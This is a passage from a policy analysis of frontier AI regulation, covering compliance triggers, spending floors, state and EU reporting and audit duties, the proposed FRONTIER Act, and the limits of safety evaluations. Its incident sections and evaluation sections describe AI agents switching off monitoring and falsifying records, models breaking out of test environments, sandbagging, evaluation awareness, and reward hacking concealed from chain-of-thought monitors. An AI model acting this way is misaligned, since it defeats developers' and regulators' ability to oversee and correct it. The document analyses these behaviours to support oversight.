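O'Keefe and Frazier would replace the date with a condition. Under what they call an automatability trigger, a rule takes effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with it. Their example is a ban on exporting models that would greatly help an amateur engineer a pathogen. At the moment, finding out whether a model is that dangerous takes a lot of expert labour, which a small company might not be able to afford. The ban would start one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated test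 existed which:

- wrongly flagged no more than 1 percent of harmless models and missed no more than 1 percent of dangerous ones
- was available to every company on fair terms for at most $10,000 per model
- produced a summary that people could easily check.

The figures are placeholders, but the results depend heavily on them. If 10 models in 1,000 are dangerous, a test that just meets the standard will flag about 10 dangerous models and about 10 harmless ones. Because about half of the flagged models will be harmless, companies would still need human experts to review the results.

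The trigger limits costs for small companies as well as large ones, and it lets software firms know that there will be a market for the test. O'Keefe and Frazier admit that the dangerous models could arrive before the test does, in which case the law would start too late. The Secretary could also decline to make the determination. A backstop date would deal with both problems. The rule would start when the tool existed or on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2029, whichever came first.

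This kind of trigger suits reporting duties better than spending floors. AI can make it cheaper to write reports or classify computing jobs, but a floor is meant to make developers spend resources, so automation can't lower its cost. Automation could still help account for that spending if the tool were accurate enough. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1 percent of safety compute as other work and 1 percent of other work as safety. A developer with a true safety share of 4.1 percent would then appear to meet a 5 percent floor, because there is much more other work to mislabel.

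### One clause, two readings

A spending floor probably needs an exit for a developer that runs out of useful safety research to do. A first draft might look like this:

> If a developer makes reasonable efforts but cannot find enough useful safety research to meet the requirement, the agency may reduce the requirement for up to one year. If the agency does not decide within 60 days, the reduction takes effect as requested.

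A hypothetical developer has 100,000 chips and must use at least 5 percent of them, or 5,000, for safety research. Its safety team uses 3,000, and the company asks for the requirement to be cut to that number. Its lawyers interpret "cannot find enough useful safety research" as referring to the company's existing team, whose managers have confirmed that they have no good experiments for another 2,000 chips. The company has advertised 40 research jobs and filled 10, which it considers "reasonable efforts". It also knows that the agency has six staff and a lot of other work, so it files a 400-page application and plans next year's budget on the assumption that the agency won't finish reading it.

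The regulator reads the same words much more strictly. In its view, useful research exists because outside researchers would gladly use the 2,000 chips, and the company's efforts were not reasonable because it offered safety candidates half of what it pays capability researchers. The regulator also takes "may" to mean that it can refuse even a good application, as EPA told Texas. But if it doesn't answer by day 60, the company's reading applies by default.

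A better draft would settle these points in advance:

> The agency may reduce the requirement by up to one half, for up to six months, if the developer shows that neither its own staff nor qualified outside researchers could use the remaining compute for safety research. The developer must have offered safety researchers the same pay as its capability researchers and offered the compute to outside researchers for at least 60 days. The full requirement applies until the agency decides. The developer must make up any reduction within the following two years.

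The company now has to test its claim by offering the chips to other people, which produces evidence that a six-person agency can check. It no longer gets a waiver just because the agency is slow. Delays can still leave a deserving company waiting, so the law should also excuse any shortfall during the wait if the agency later grants the request. The debt makes a waiver worth taking only when the shortage is real and temporary. If the shortage lasts, the developer will apply again with a growing debt, and legislators should reconsider the percentage.

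The two sides could still argue about who counts as a "qualified" outside researcher. A company would define the term narrowly if it wanted the waiver and broadly if it wanted to get rid of its quota cheaply, so the agency should keep the list of qualified researchers itself.

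## What developers must report

Spending floors and their waivers are still proposals, but reporting duties are already law. This section uses the example of a hypothetical company that trains models above the computing threshold, earns $3 billion a year and sells its models in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. The example is set in 2028, the first year in which all four sets of rules will apply in full, unless Congress replaces the state laws before then.

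California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. New York's governor signed the original version in December 2025, then on 27 March 2026 signed changes she had negotiated with lawmakers, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier text and closely follows California's law, so summaries written in 2025 are unreliable. For example, the original covered only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), but the final version dropped that test.

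The Illinois House passed its bill 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. Under the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, only the safety framework and annual audit requirements begin in 2028. The other duties begin when the act takes effect in January 2027. The National Law Review (2026), however, gives 2028 as the start date for many of the substantive duties.

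All three states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

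The EU's AI Act covers systemic risk, a broader category that also includes harmful manipulation and threats to basic rights. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US threshold. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers can meet the Act's duties, and the Commission's AI Office supervises compliance.

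| | California | New York | Illinois | EU (Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Presumed over 10^25 operations |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
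| Safety framework | Public | Public | Public | Full text to the AI Office; public summary if needed |
| Report on a new model | Public, by release | Public, by release | Public, by release | Full report to the AI Office by release; public summary if needed |
| Periodic report | Internal-use risks, every 3 months or on the developer's own reasonable schedule; confidential, to the Office of Emergency Services | Internal-use risks, every 3 months or on an agreed schedule; confidential, to the Department of Financial Services | Internal-use risks, every 3 months or on an agreed schedule; confidential, to the emergency management agency | Updated model report, usually every 6 months for the most capable models on sale; to the AI Office |
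| Incident report | 15 days; confidential, to the Office of Emergency Services | 72 hours; confidential, to the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; confidential, to the emergency management agency and attorney general | 2 to 15 days; to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same | No separate deadline |
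| Changed framework | Public, with reasons, within 30 days | Same | Same | To the AI Office within 5 business days |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes; redacted report is public | No |

### Publishing the framework

The company begins the year with a safety framework on its website. California requires the framework to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using its models internally. Illinois and New York copied the list almost word for word. New York also requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject.

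None of the states sets a minimum standard for what the company writes in its framework. The company could say it will add safeguards against biological weapons only once a model can guide a novice through every step of making a pathogen. This would be far too late, but the framework would still cover the required subject. The company must follow what it has published, so a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one.

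The EU's Code requires more of the companies that sign it. They commit to what the European Commission calls a "state-of-the-art" framework for keeping the systemic risks from their models acceptable. They must send the full text to the AI Office within five business days of adopting it, but they have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. European officials may therefore see more than Californian officials do, while the European public sees less than the Californian public.

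### Releasing a model

In spring, the company releases a new model. Each of the three states requires it to publish a transparency report by the day of release. Every frontier developer must report seven basic facts, none of which concerns safety testing: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

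A large frontier developer must also summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. It can put these summaries in its system card, the technical document that developers usually publish with a new model. Illinois also requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, which would let researchers compare models automatically.

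The laws don't say how long or detailed a summary must be. A company could argue that this satisfies all four requirements:

> We assessed the model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks under our framework. It did not reach our threshold for extra safeguards in any area. An outside organisation carried out part of the biological testing. We applied the standard safeguards in section 4 of our framework.

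The summary leaves out which tests the company ran, how the model scored and how close it came to a threshold. It also leaves out whether the testers had a version of the model without its safeguards, how many days the outside organisation had and what it concluded. None of the state laws expressly requires these details, and none requires the company to report how much it spent on safety.

The main limit on what a developer can leave out is the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the outside organisation had warned that the model was dangerous, reporting only that the organisation took part would probably be misleading. But the ban doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so it would be hard to challenge a developer for leaving out a test it honestly considered unimportant.

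The company can also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. None of the three laws generally requires it to send the full version to the state. New York's law lets the state's new AI office write further reporting rules, which could include a requirement to submit frameworks.

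Redactions matter less because the company only has to publish a summary. It must give a reason if it blacks out test scores in that summary, but not if it leaves them out entirely.

For the EU, the company writes a much fuller model report and gives it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale. The Code requires this report to explain how the company evaluated the model and what it found, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random examples help officials tell whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a badly designed test. The company must also attach any reports from independent outside evaluators, or explain why it didn't use any.

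### Models that stay inside the company

A company must publish a state transparency report on a powerful model only if it releases the model. It doesn't have to publish one if it uses the model only for its own research, or if it gives outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

For internal use, the states instead require the company to send each of them a confidential summary every three months of "any assessment" of the catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. In California, the company can choose a different schedule if it is reasonable and the company gives written notice. New York and Illinois require the state's agreement to the change.

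The word "any" leaves a gap, since a company that made no assessment in a given quarter could say it had nothing to summarise. The framework partly closes this gap, because the company must describe in it how it assesses internal risks, and skipping a promised assessment would break the law in another way. But a company that wanted to report little could promise only one assessment a year.

The EU's periodic reports cover models on the market. A company normally updates the model reports for its most capable models every six months, unless little has changed or a more capable model is about to replace the current one.

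### Reporting an incident

At 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March 2028, the company's engineers discover that an AI agent doing internal research has switched off part of its monitoring and falsified the records to hide it. They conclude that the model is considerably more dangerous than they had thought. All three states would count this as a critical safety incident, because the model deceived its developer to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

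The company must report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and to California by 21 March. If its engineers thought someone might soon die or be seriously injured, it would have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

The states ask for very little information. California's and New York's forms require the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The company may correct the report if it learns more, but does not have to.

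A European incident report includes the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the model's role in the incident, the root cause and the corrective action, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The company then sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission published a standard template for these reports in November 2025 (MLex, 2025).

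But the company might not have to report this incident to the EU. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. An incident in which an agent deceived its developer but harmed nobody and stayed inside the company's own systems may not fit any of these categories.

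The state definitions also have a large gap. None of the three states would require a report if foreign spies copied the weights of a company's best model and nobody was hurt, because stealing weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Yet the thieves could run the model without its safeguards for years. The Code treats a serious theft of weights as a cybersecurity breach, which developers must report within five days.

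A $200 million theft by an autonomous agent would also probably fall below the states' threshold, since it would cause much less than $1 billion of damage and injure no one. In the EU, it could count as serious harm to property.

The incident reports that developers file with the states are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so the public would learn little from them. Each state will publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because there are so few developers, officials may have to leave out most of the details to keep a company anonymous.

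### The hacks of summer 2026

Incidents have already tested these definitions. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then announced that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. It blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm helping it run the tests, and said the models had not deliberately tried to escape, according to Tabu's *Comisia Europeană intervine după incidentele cu inteligența artificială. OpenAI și Anthropic, vizate*.

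California's law was the only one of the three state laws in force. The Institute for Progress is probably right that the law didn't require a report from OpenAI, and the same seems true of Anthropic. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control apply only if someone is hurt, and nobody is known to have been. There is also no sign of damage on the scale of a catastrophic risk. The remaining category, deception, excludes evaluations designed to provoke it, but a hacking test has a different purpose, so a model that deceived its developer during one could still trigger a report. If Anthropic's account is right, its models did not try to deceive it. New York and Illinois use the same four categories, so their laws would not have changed the result.

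The European Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits these events much better. The dispute there is whether the AI Act covers a model still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reads the Code's incident duties as applying throughout a model's life, including before release. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market.

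The official's reading seems sensible, because an outside company faces the same danger whether or not the model attacking it is on sale. Under this reading, however, a developer may learn only after an escape that it had a duty to report.

Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before announcing them, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). In October, the Commission asked them for more information, including whether the hacks had affected European organisations. People who spoke to Bloomberg for *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January and could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was examining the companies' replies.

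### Changing the framework

New York and Illinois follow California in letting a developer weaken its safeguards without permission, as long as it publishes any material change to its framework, and its reasons, within 30 days. For example, a company could change its framework on 1 June, release a model with a weaker safeguard on 10 June, and publish the change and its reasons on 1 July, three weeks after customers started using the model. The company also has to review the framework every year, but it can decide that no update is needed.

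The AI Office would learn of the change within five business days. It also has more power to respond than the states do. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### The audit that California dropped and Illinois adopted

California's lawmakers considered requiring a yearly audit but removed it before passing SB 53. The official reason is unclear. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists audits among several stricter ideas that were dropped, and says that the law reflects the work of an expert group convened by the governor. Lawmakers probably already doubted that the audit was practical, since the earlier version would not have required it until 2030, and they probably wanted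 to keep the bill modest because the governor had vetoed SB 1047 the year before.

Unlike California, Illinois will require covered developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Lawmakers clarified the auditors' qualifications and the contents of the audit after hearing concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency, according to the Daily Herald. They also postponed the start from 2027 to 2028.

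The auditor can see all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company published. But the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets, although they could make complicated test results hard to check.

The audit report must describe:

- whether the company substantially complied, and any material departures from the rules
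- the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority
- the audit's methods, the information reviewed and the people involved
- any conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them.

The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

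The audit checks compliance only with the section of the act that covers frameworks, model reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the act doesn't directly require the auditor to check that the state received every report it should have. An auditor might still notice an unreported incident, because the company has to follow its framework, which must describe how the company responds to incidents.

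The auditor only has to judge whether the company followed its framework, not whether the framework is good. The company also chooses its own auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has some reason to be lenient.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would address some of these weaknesses. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026, and supporters will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

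The bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and divides developers into tiers by their revenue and spending over the previous three years. A developer must pass both tests to enter a higher tier.

A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a framework, undergo an annual audit much like Illinois's, and report on internal risks every three months. Unlike the states, the federal government would set minimum requirements for the framework. It would also receive unredacted copies of any documents that developers publish with redactions.

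A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Anthropic would almost certainly qualify, given its revenue and its spending on research compute and staff.

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. To get a licence, the organisation must prove its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan for testing whether developers reduce risks enough. It therefore has to judge whether a developer has done enough, which the Illinois auditor doesn't have to do.

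The organisation would report its findings to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to say how it will respond to any recommendations, and the organisation would have another seven to say whether that response is enough. If new evidence overturned an earlier favourable finding, the organisation would have to report this within a week. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model.

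Under the bill, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. If the developer expects $20 billion of benefits, the model passes. The standard is therefore quite permissive for valuable models. Both figures would also be very hard to estimate, and the benefits go largely to the developer and its customers, while anyone could suffer the damage.

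The bill requires the developer to respond to the assessment's recommendations, but leaves Commerce to decide by regulation when the developer must take corrective action. The verification organisation has a stronger incentive to be honest than an ordinary auditor does. It can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately safe, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. In return, the bill protects it from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes.

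The bill also defines an incident more broadly, to include any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, whether or not someone is hurt. This definition would probably have covered the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face. It is less clear whether it would have covered Anthropic's incidents, because the bill doesn't define loss of control, and a company could argue that a badly configured test doesn't count.

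### Whether federal law should replace the state laws

Developers would prefer not to answer to 50 different states, and so far they have largely avoided it because the three state laws are so similar. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed these laws as the basis for a national standard built by the states, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". The imaginary company still has to meet different deadlines for reporting incidents, register separately in New York and Illinois, and help pay for supervision in both.

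The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about transparency, outside audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and could sue developers that broke the federal rules. It isn't clear whether "new" covers duties already in state law. The bill bars states from enforcing new obligations as well as adopting them, which suggests that existing duties are covered.

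If so, the bill could leave the gap between state and federal rules that Khan warned about. The ban on state rules would take effect immediately, but developers would have a year to publish a federal framework, and the government would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports. Keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement took effect would avoid this gap.

The bill might leave intact the spending floor that Senator Becker has proposed in California, because a requirement to devote a percentage of research to safety is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incidents. It would probably block the public reports and independent verification that go with the floor, so California could require the spending but would struggle to check it.

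The burden on small companies is a weaker objection to the existing laws than to most regulation. The laws impose no duties on a company that has never trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million has to publish the seven basic facts about each new model, report incidents, avoid misleading statements and respect whistleblowers' rights, but it doesn't need a framework or an audit. The main penalty sections in all three states apply only to large frontier developers.

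The federal bill would reach some smaller companies. A start-up with $60 million of revenue over three years and $1.5 billion of development spending would need a framework and an audit, even though its revenue is well below the states' threshold. This seems reasonable for a company that can afford to spend that much on AI. But a start-up with the same spending and no revenue would avoid the heavier duties under both the bill and the state laws, however dangerous its models were.

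The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Better training methods may eventually let a company build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, and Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. California expects its Department of Technology to review the state's definitions every year and recommend changes in either direction, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

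## Why reported evaluation results are hard to verify

A developer might report that it tested whether its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and that the model did not show this capability. Most readers will conclude that the model can't give such help. A regulator can easily confirm that the developer ran the test, but it is much harder to tell whether the result supports that conclusion.

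In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) call this kind of reasoning an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe enough because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. They want developers to present it as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power. The reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing.

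For the sentence about biological weapons to convince such a reviewer, all of these things would have to be true:

- The developer defined the capability precisely enough for two people to agree on whether a result shows it.
- The testers got the best performance out of the model.
- The model did not behave differently because it recognised the test.
- The score measures danger, and not something else that rises and falls with it.
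- Nobody trained the model on the measure, even by accident.
- The testers ran enough trials to catch rare failures.
- The model they tested is the one people use.

Developers often don't define their capability thresholds clearly. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) points to a threshold in OpenAI's framework that depended on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, a phrase that reasonable observers could interpret differently. Pistillo proposes that a standards body list the smaller skills a model needs to do something dangerous. A model that lacks a necessary skill can't complete the whole task alone, but a person or another program could supply that skill, so failing a test for it doesn't rule out the danger.

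### What testers manage to draw out of a model

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model that succeeds in a test has the capability, but a model that fails may still have it, because the testers may have used poor instructions, provided the wrong tools or stopped too early.

If a model has a 2 percent chance of completing a difficult task on each attempt, testers who try ten times will see only failures 82 percent of the time. Someone who can make 200 attempts, and can tell when one has worked, has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

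Developers acknowledge this weakness. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) stated that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of sabotage capabilities. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, describes a test of whether the model could choose the best moments for rare harmful actions. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that Anthropic had elicited the model's abilities too poorly to have much confidence in the result and had no other test to use.

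Safety training also complicates capability tests, because a model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. Developers therefore run many of these tests with some safeguards switched off, which makes the tests more dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) confirms that the Claude models that broke into other organisations' systems were running without the safeguards that ship with released models. The company later paused many of the evaluations that give models internet access, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The pause was sensible, but a model without internet access may do worse in a test than it would when used by a real attacker.

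Sometimes the right test doesn't exist when a model is released. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, nobody had a standard measure of how well a model can control what it writes in its own reasoning. This ability matters because developers read a model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour. According to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), researchers later built such a measure and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, and it still outscored newer models in October 2026. A report written at the release could truthfully have said that no test showed the ability.

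Arguments that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability also expire as models improve. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, presents tests of two abilities a model would need to scheme, which means to pursue its own aims while deceiving its developer. The model would have to understand its own situation and be able to reason its way around oversight. The researchers argued that a model that fails these tests very likely can't scheme successfully, and they applied this argument to the Gemini models of the time.

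Google could not rely on the same argument for Gemini 4 Argon, which it released in October 2026. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company wrote that it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the level of stealth and situational awareness at which it might evade human oversight. Google now has to show that its safeguards work, which is harder than pointing to a test the model failed.

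Buhl and colleagues propose giving the safety case an expiry date. Their example case includes a margin for a year of improvements to prompts and tools, and for some additional training. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

### Models that recognise a test

A test predicts a model's real behaviour only if the model behaves the same way during the test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Kumari adds that Anthropic thinks its models may do this more consistently than researchers believe.

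A model can distort its evaluation results in two ways. In a capability test, it may do worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's report suggests that a model might do this because a person told it to, or by its own choice, for example to improve its chances of being deployed. In a behaviour test, the model may act more carefully than it would with a real customer.

Believing that it is in a test can also make a model look less safe than it is. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. If the models believed they were in a simulation, they may have acted more boldly than they would have in a setting they knew was real. A developer therefore can't correct test results by assuming that real behaviour is always a little worse.

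Evaluators usually measure evaluation awareness by looking for places where the model writes that it may be in a test. This misses any recognition that the model doesn't put into words, which can make the measured rate of misbehaviour much too low. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4 of 100 trials and writes in 20 of the others that it is probably being tested. Excluding those 20 gives a rate of 4 in 80, or 5 percent. But if the model recognised another 60 trials as tests without saying so, and behaved well in all of them, it thought the situation was real in only 20 trials. It misbehaved in 4 of those, or 20 percent.

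Newer models seem better at recognising tests. Mowshowitz notes that evaluation awareness is much higher in Gemini 4 Argon than in Google's earlier models, though the evidence is mixed on how much it changed the results. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which a report on bioweapons tests would hardly have needed a few years ago.

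More realistic tests should help, and Anthropic is working on them, but they can't settle the question because researchers have no reliable way to find out what a model has noticed but not mentioned.

### Safety scores that follow capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) examined whether popular safety tests measured anything apart from how capable a model was. The researchers combined dozens of language models' results on standard capability tests into a single score for each model, then checked how closely results on each safety test followed that score. Results on many safety tests followed it closely and also rose with training compute. A company could therefore build a more capable model by ordinary means and present its better safety test score as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

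A model that knows more facts will repeat fewer myths on a quiz about common misconceptions, so its truthfulness score rises even if nobody has done anything to make it more honest. More knowledge has the opposite effect on tests of dangerous knowledge, where a model that knows more biology appears less safe because it also knows more about pathogens.

One remedy is to compare each model's safety score with the score expected from its capability. If a 10-point gain in capability usually comes with an 8-point gain on a safety test, and a new model gains 10 points in capability and 9 on the safety test, only 1 point is left to attribute to safety work. A regulator would need a figure like this to judge whether a spending floor was achieving anything. The full score matters more for deciding whether to release the model, because people benefit from getting less false medical advice whether safety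 work or greater capability caused the improvement.

By November 2026, Anthropic, a leading developer, was making similar criticisms of its own industry's tests. According to Ryan, the company warned that tests are easy to manipulate and that results can change with the question format (multiple-choice or open-ended) or even the order of the answers. It also urged developers to measure whether a model's answers make harm more or less likely, instead of only what the model can do.

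Anthropic also criticised the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model turns down. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, even if it turns away a suicidal person who needs help. The company recommends also measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests. It recommends testing long conversations too, because a model that handles the first message well may give a harmful answer by the fifth.

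Even with good tests and accurate results, a company can give a misleading impression by choosing flattering comparisons. Mowshowitz complains that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. He found this clearest in the results on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

### When training acts on the measure

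Many developers monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. Among other things, they look for reward hacking, in which the model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. For example, a programming model might write code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google where a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Training rewards both equally because the penalty depends on the text.

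Cheng quotes these figures from Google's safety report. During training, hacking-related terms became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

The table shows what this means for a model that takes 100 shortcuts at the start, assuming that shortcuts rose by 26 percent, as the signs of them did.

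| Measure | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 | Down 61% |
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 | Down 10% |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 | Up 26% |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 | About four times as many |

The problem had got worse, but an observer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that it had shrunk by more than half. Although the count of those words fell by 61 percent, on these assumptions the number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by only about a tenth, so the model was probably using fewer or different words for many of the shortcuts it still mentioned.

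Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account. In that run, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change, rather than some other effect of long training. The evidence is limited because Google analysed a small existing run that was not part of any production model, and a larger model might respond differently.

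The result agrees with earlier work. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* found that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" did not stop most of its misbehaviour and led it to hide its intentions. Google says it avoids training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, and has urged other developers to keep their models' reasoning transparent too.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. The monitor's count of suspicious words is a fair guide to suspicious behaviour while nobody acts on the count, but it stops being reliable once training pushes it down.

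Reporting duties could create the same pressure in a milder form. If a developer has to publish how often its monitor raises an alarm, managers will want that number to fall. Even if they never train on it directly, they might make ten versions of a model and release the one with the fewest alarms, which may be the one that reveals the least. A reported alarm rate means little unless the developer also states whether anyone used the monitor's output to train the model or to choose between versions.

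### No failures in a thousand trials

An evaluation that finds no dangerous behavior only sets an upper limit on how often the model behaves dangerously. If a developer runs 1,000 independent trials without a failure, that limit is about 0.3 percent at 95 percent confidence, which still allows about 3,000 failures in a million uses.

If a model completes a large number of trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3 divided by the number of trials. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million uses would therefore take about 3 million trials without a failure. The example safety case by Buhl and colleagues sets a limit of a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. To demonstrate this by testing alone, a developer would have to observe about 30 million years of operation without such an event.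 Claims about very rare disasters therefore have to rest mostly on arguments about why they can't happen, such as that the model isn't capable of causing them or that its safeguards are strong enough to prevent them.

Anthropic's search for its own incidents shows how easily a sample can miss rare events. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) from cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. A random sample of 1,000 of those transcripts would have had about a 98 percent chance of missing all three.

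Anthropic used a random sample of about this size when it looked for sandbagging by Opus 4.6, drawing 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, according to Mowshowitz. The transcripts came from a mix of model versions, including two that were only partly trained. If a quarter came from the final version that customers received, finding no sandbagging would rule out only sandbagging rates above about 1.2 percent for that version.

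The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Testers often write a small number of scenarios and run each one many times. If the model reacts to a given scenario much the same way each time, testers learn little more from 20 runs each of 50 scenarios than from 50 trials. The upper limit then rises from 0.3 to 5.8 percent.

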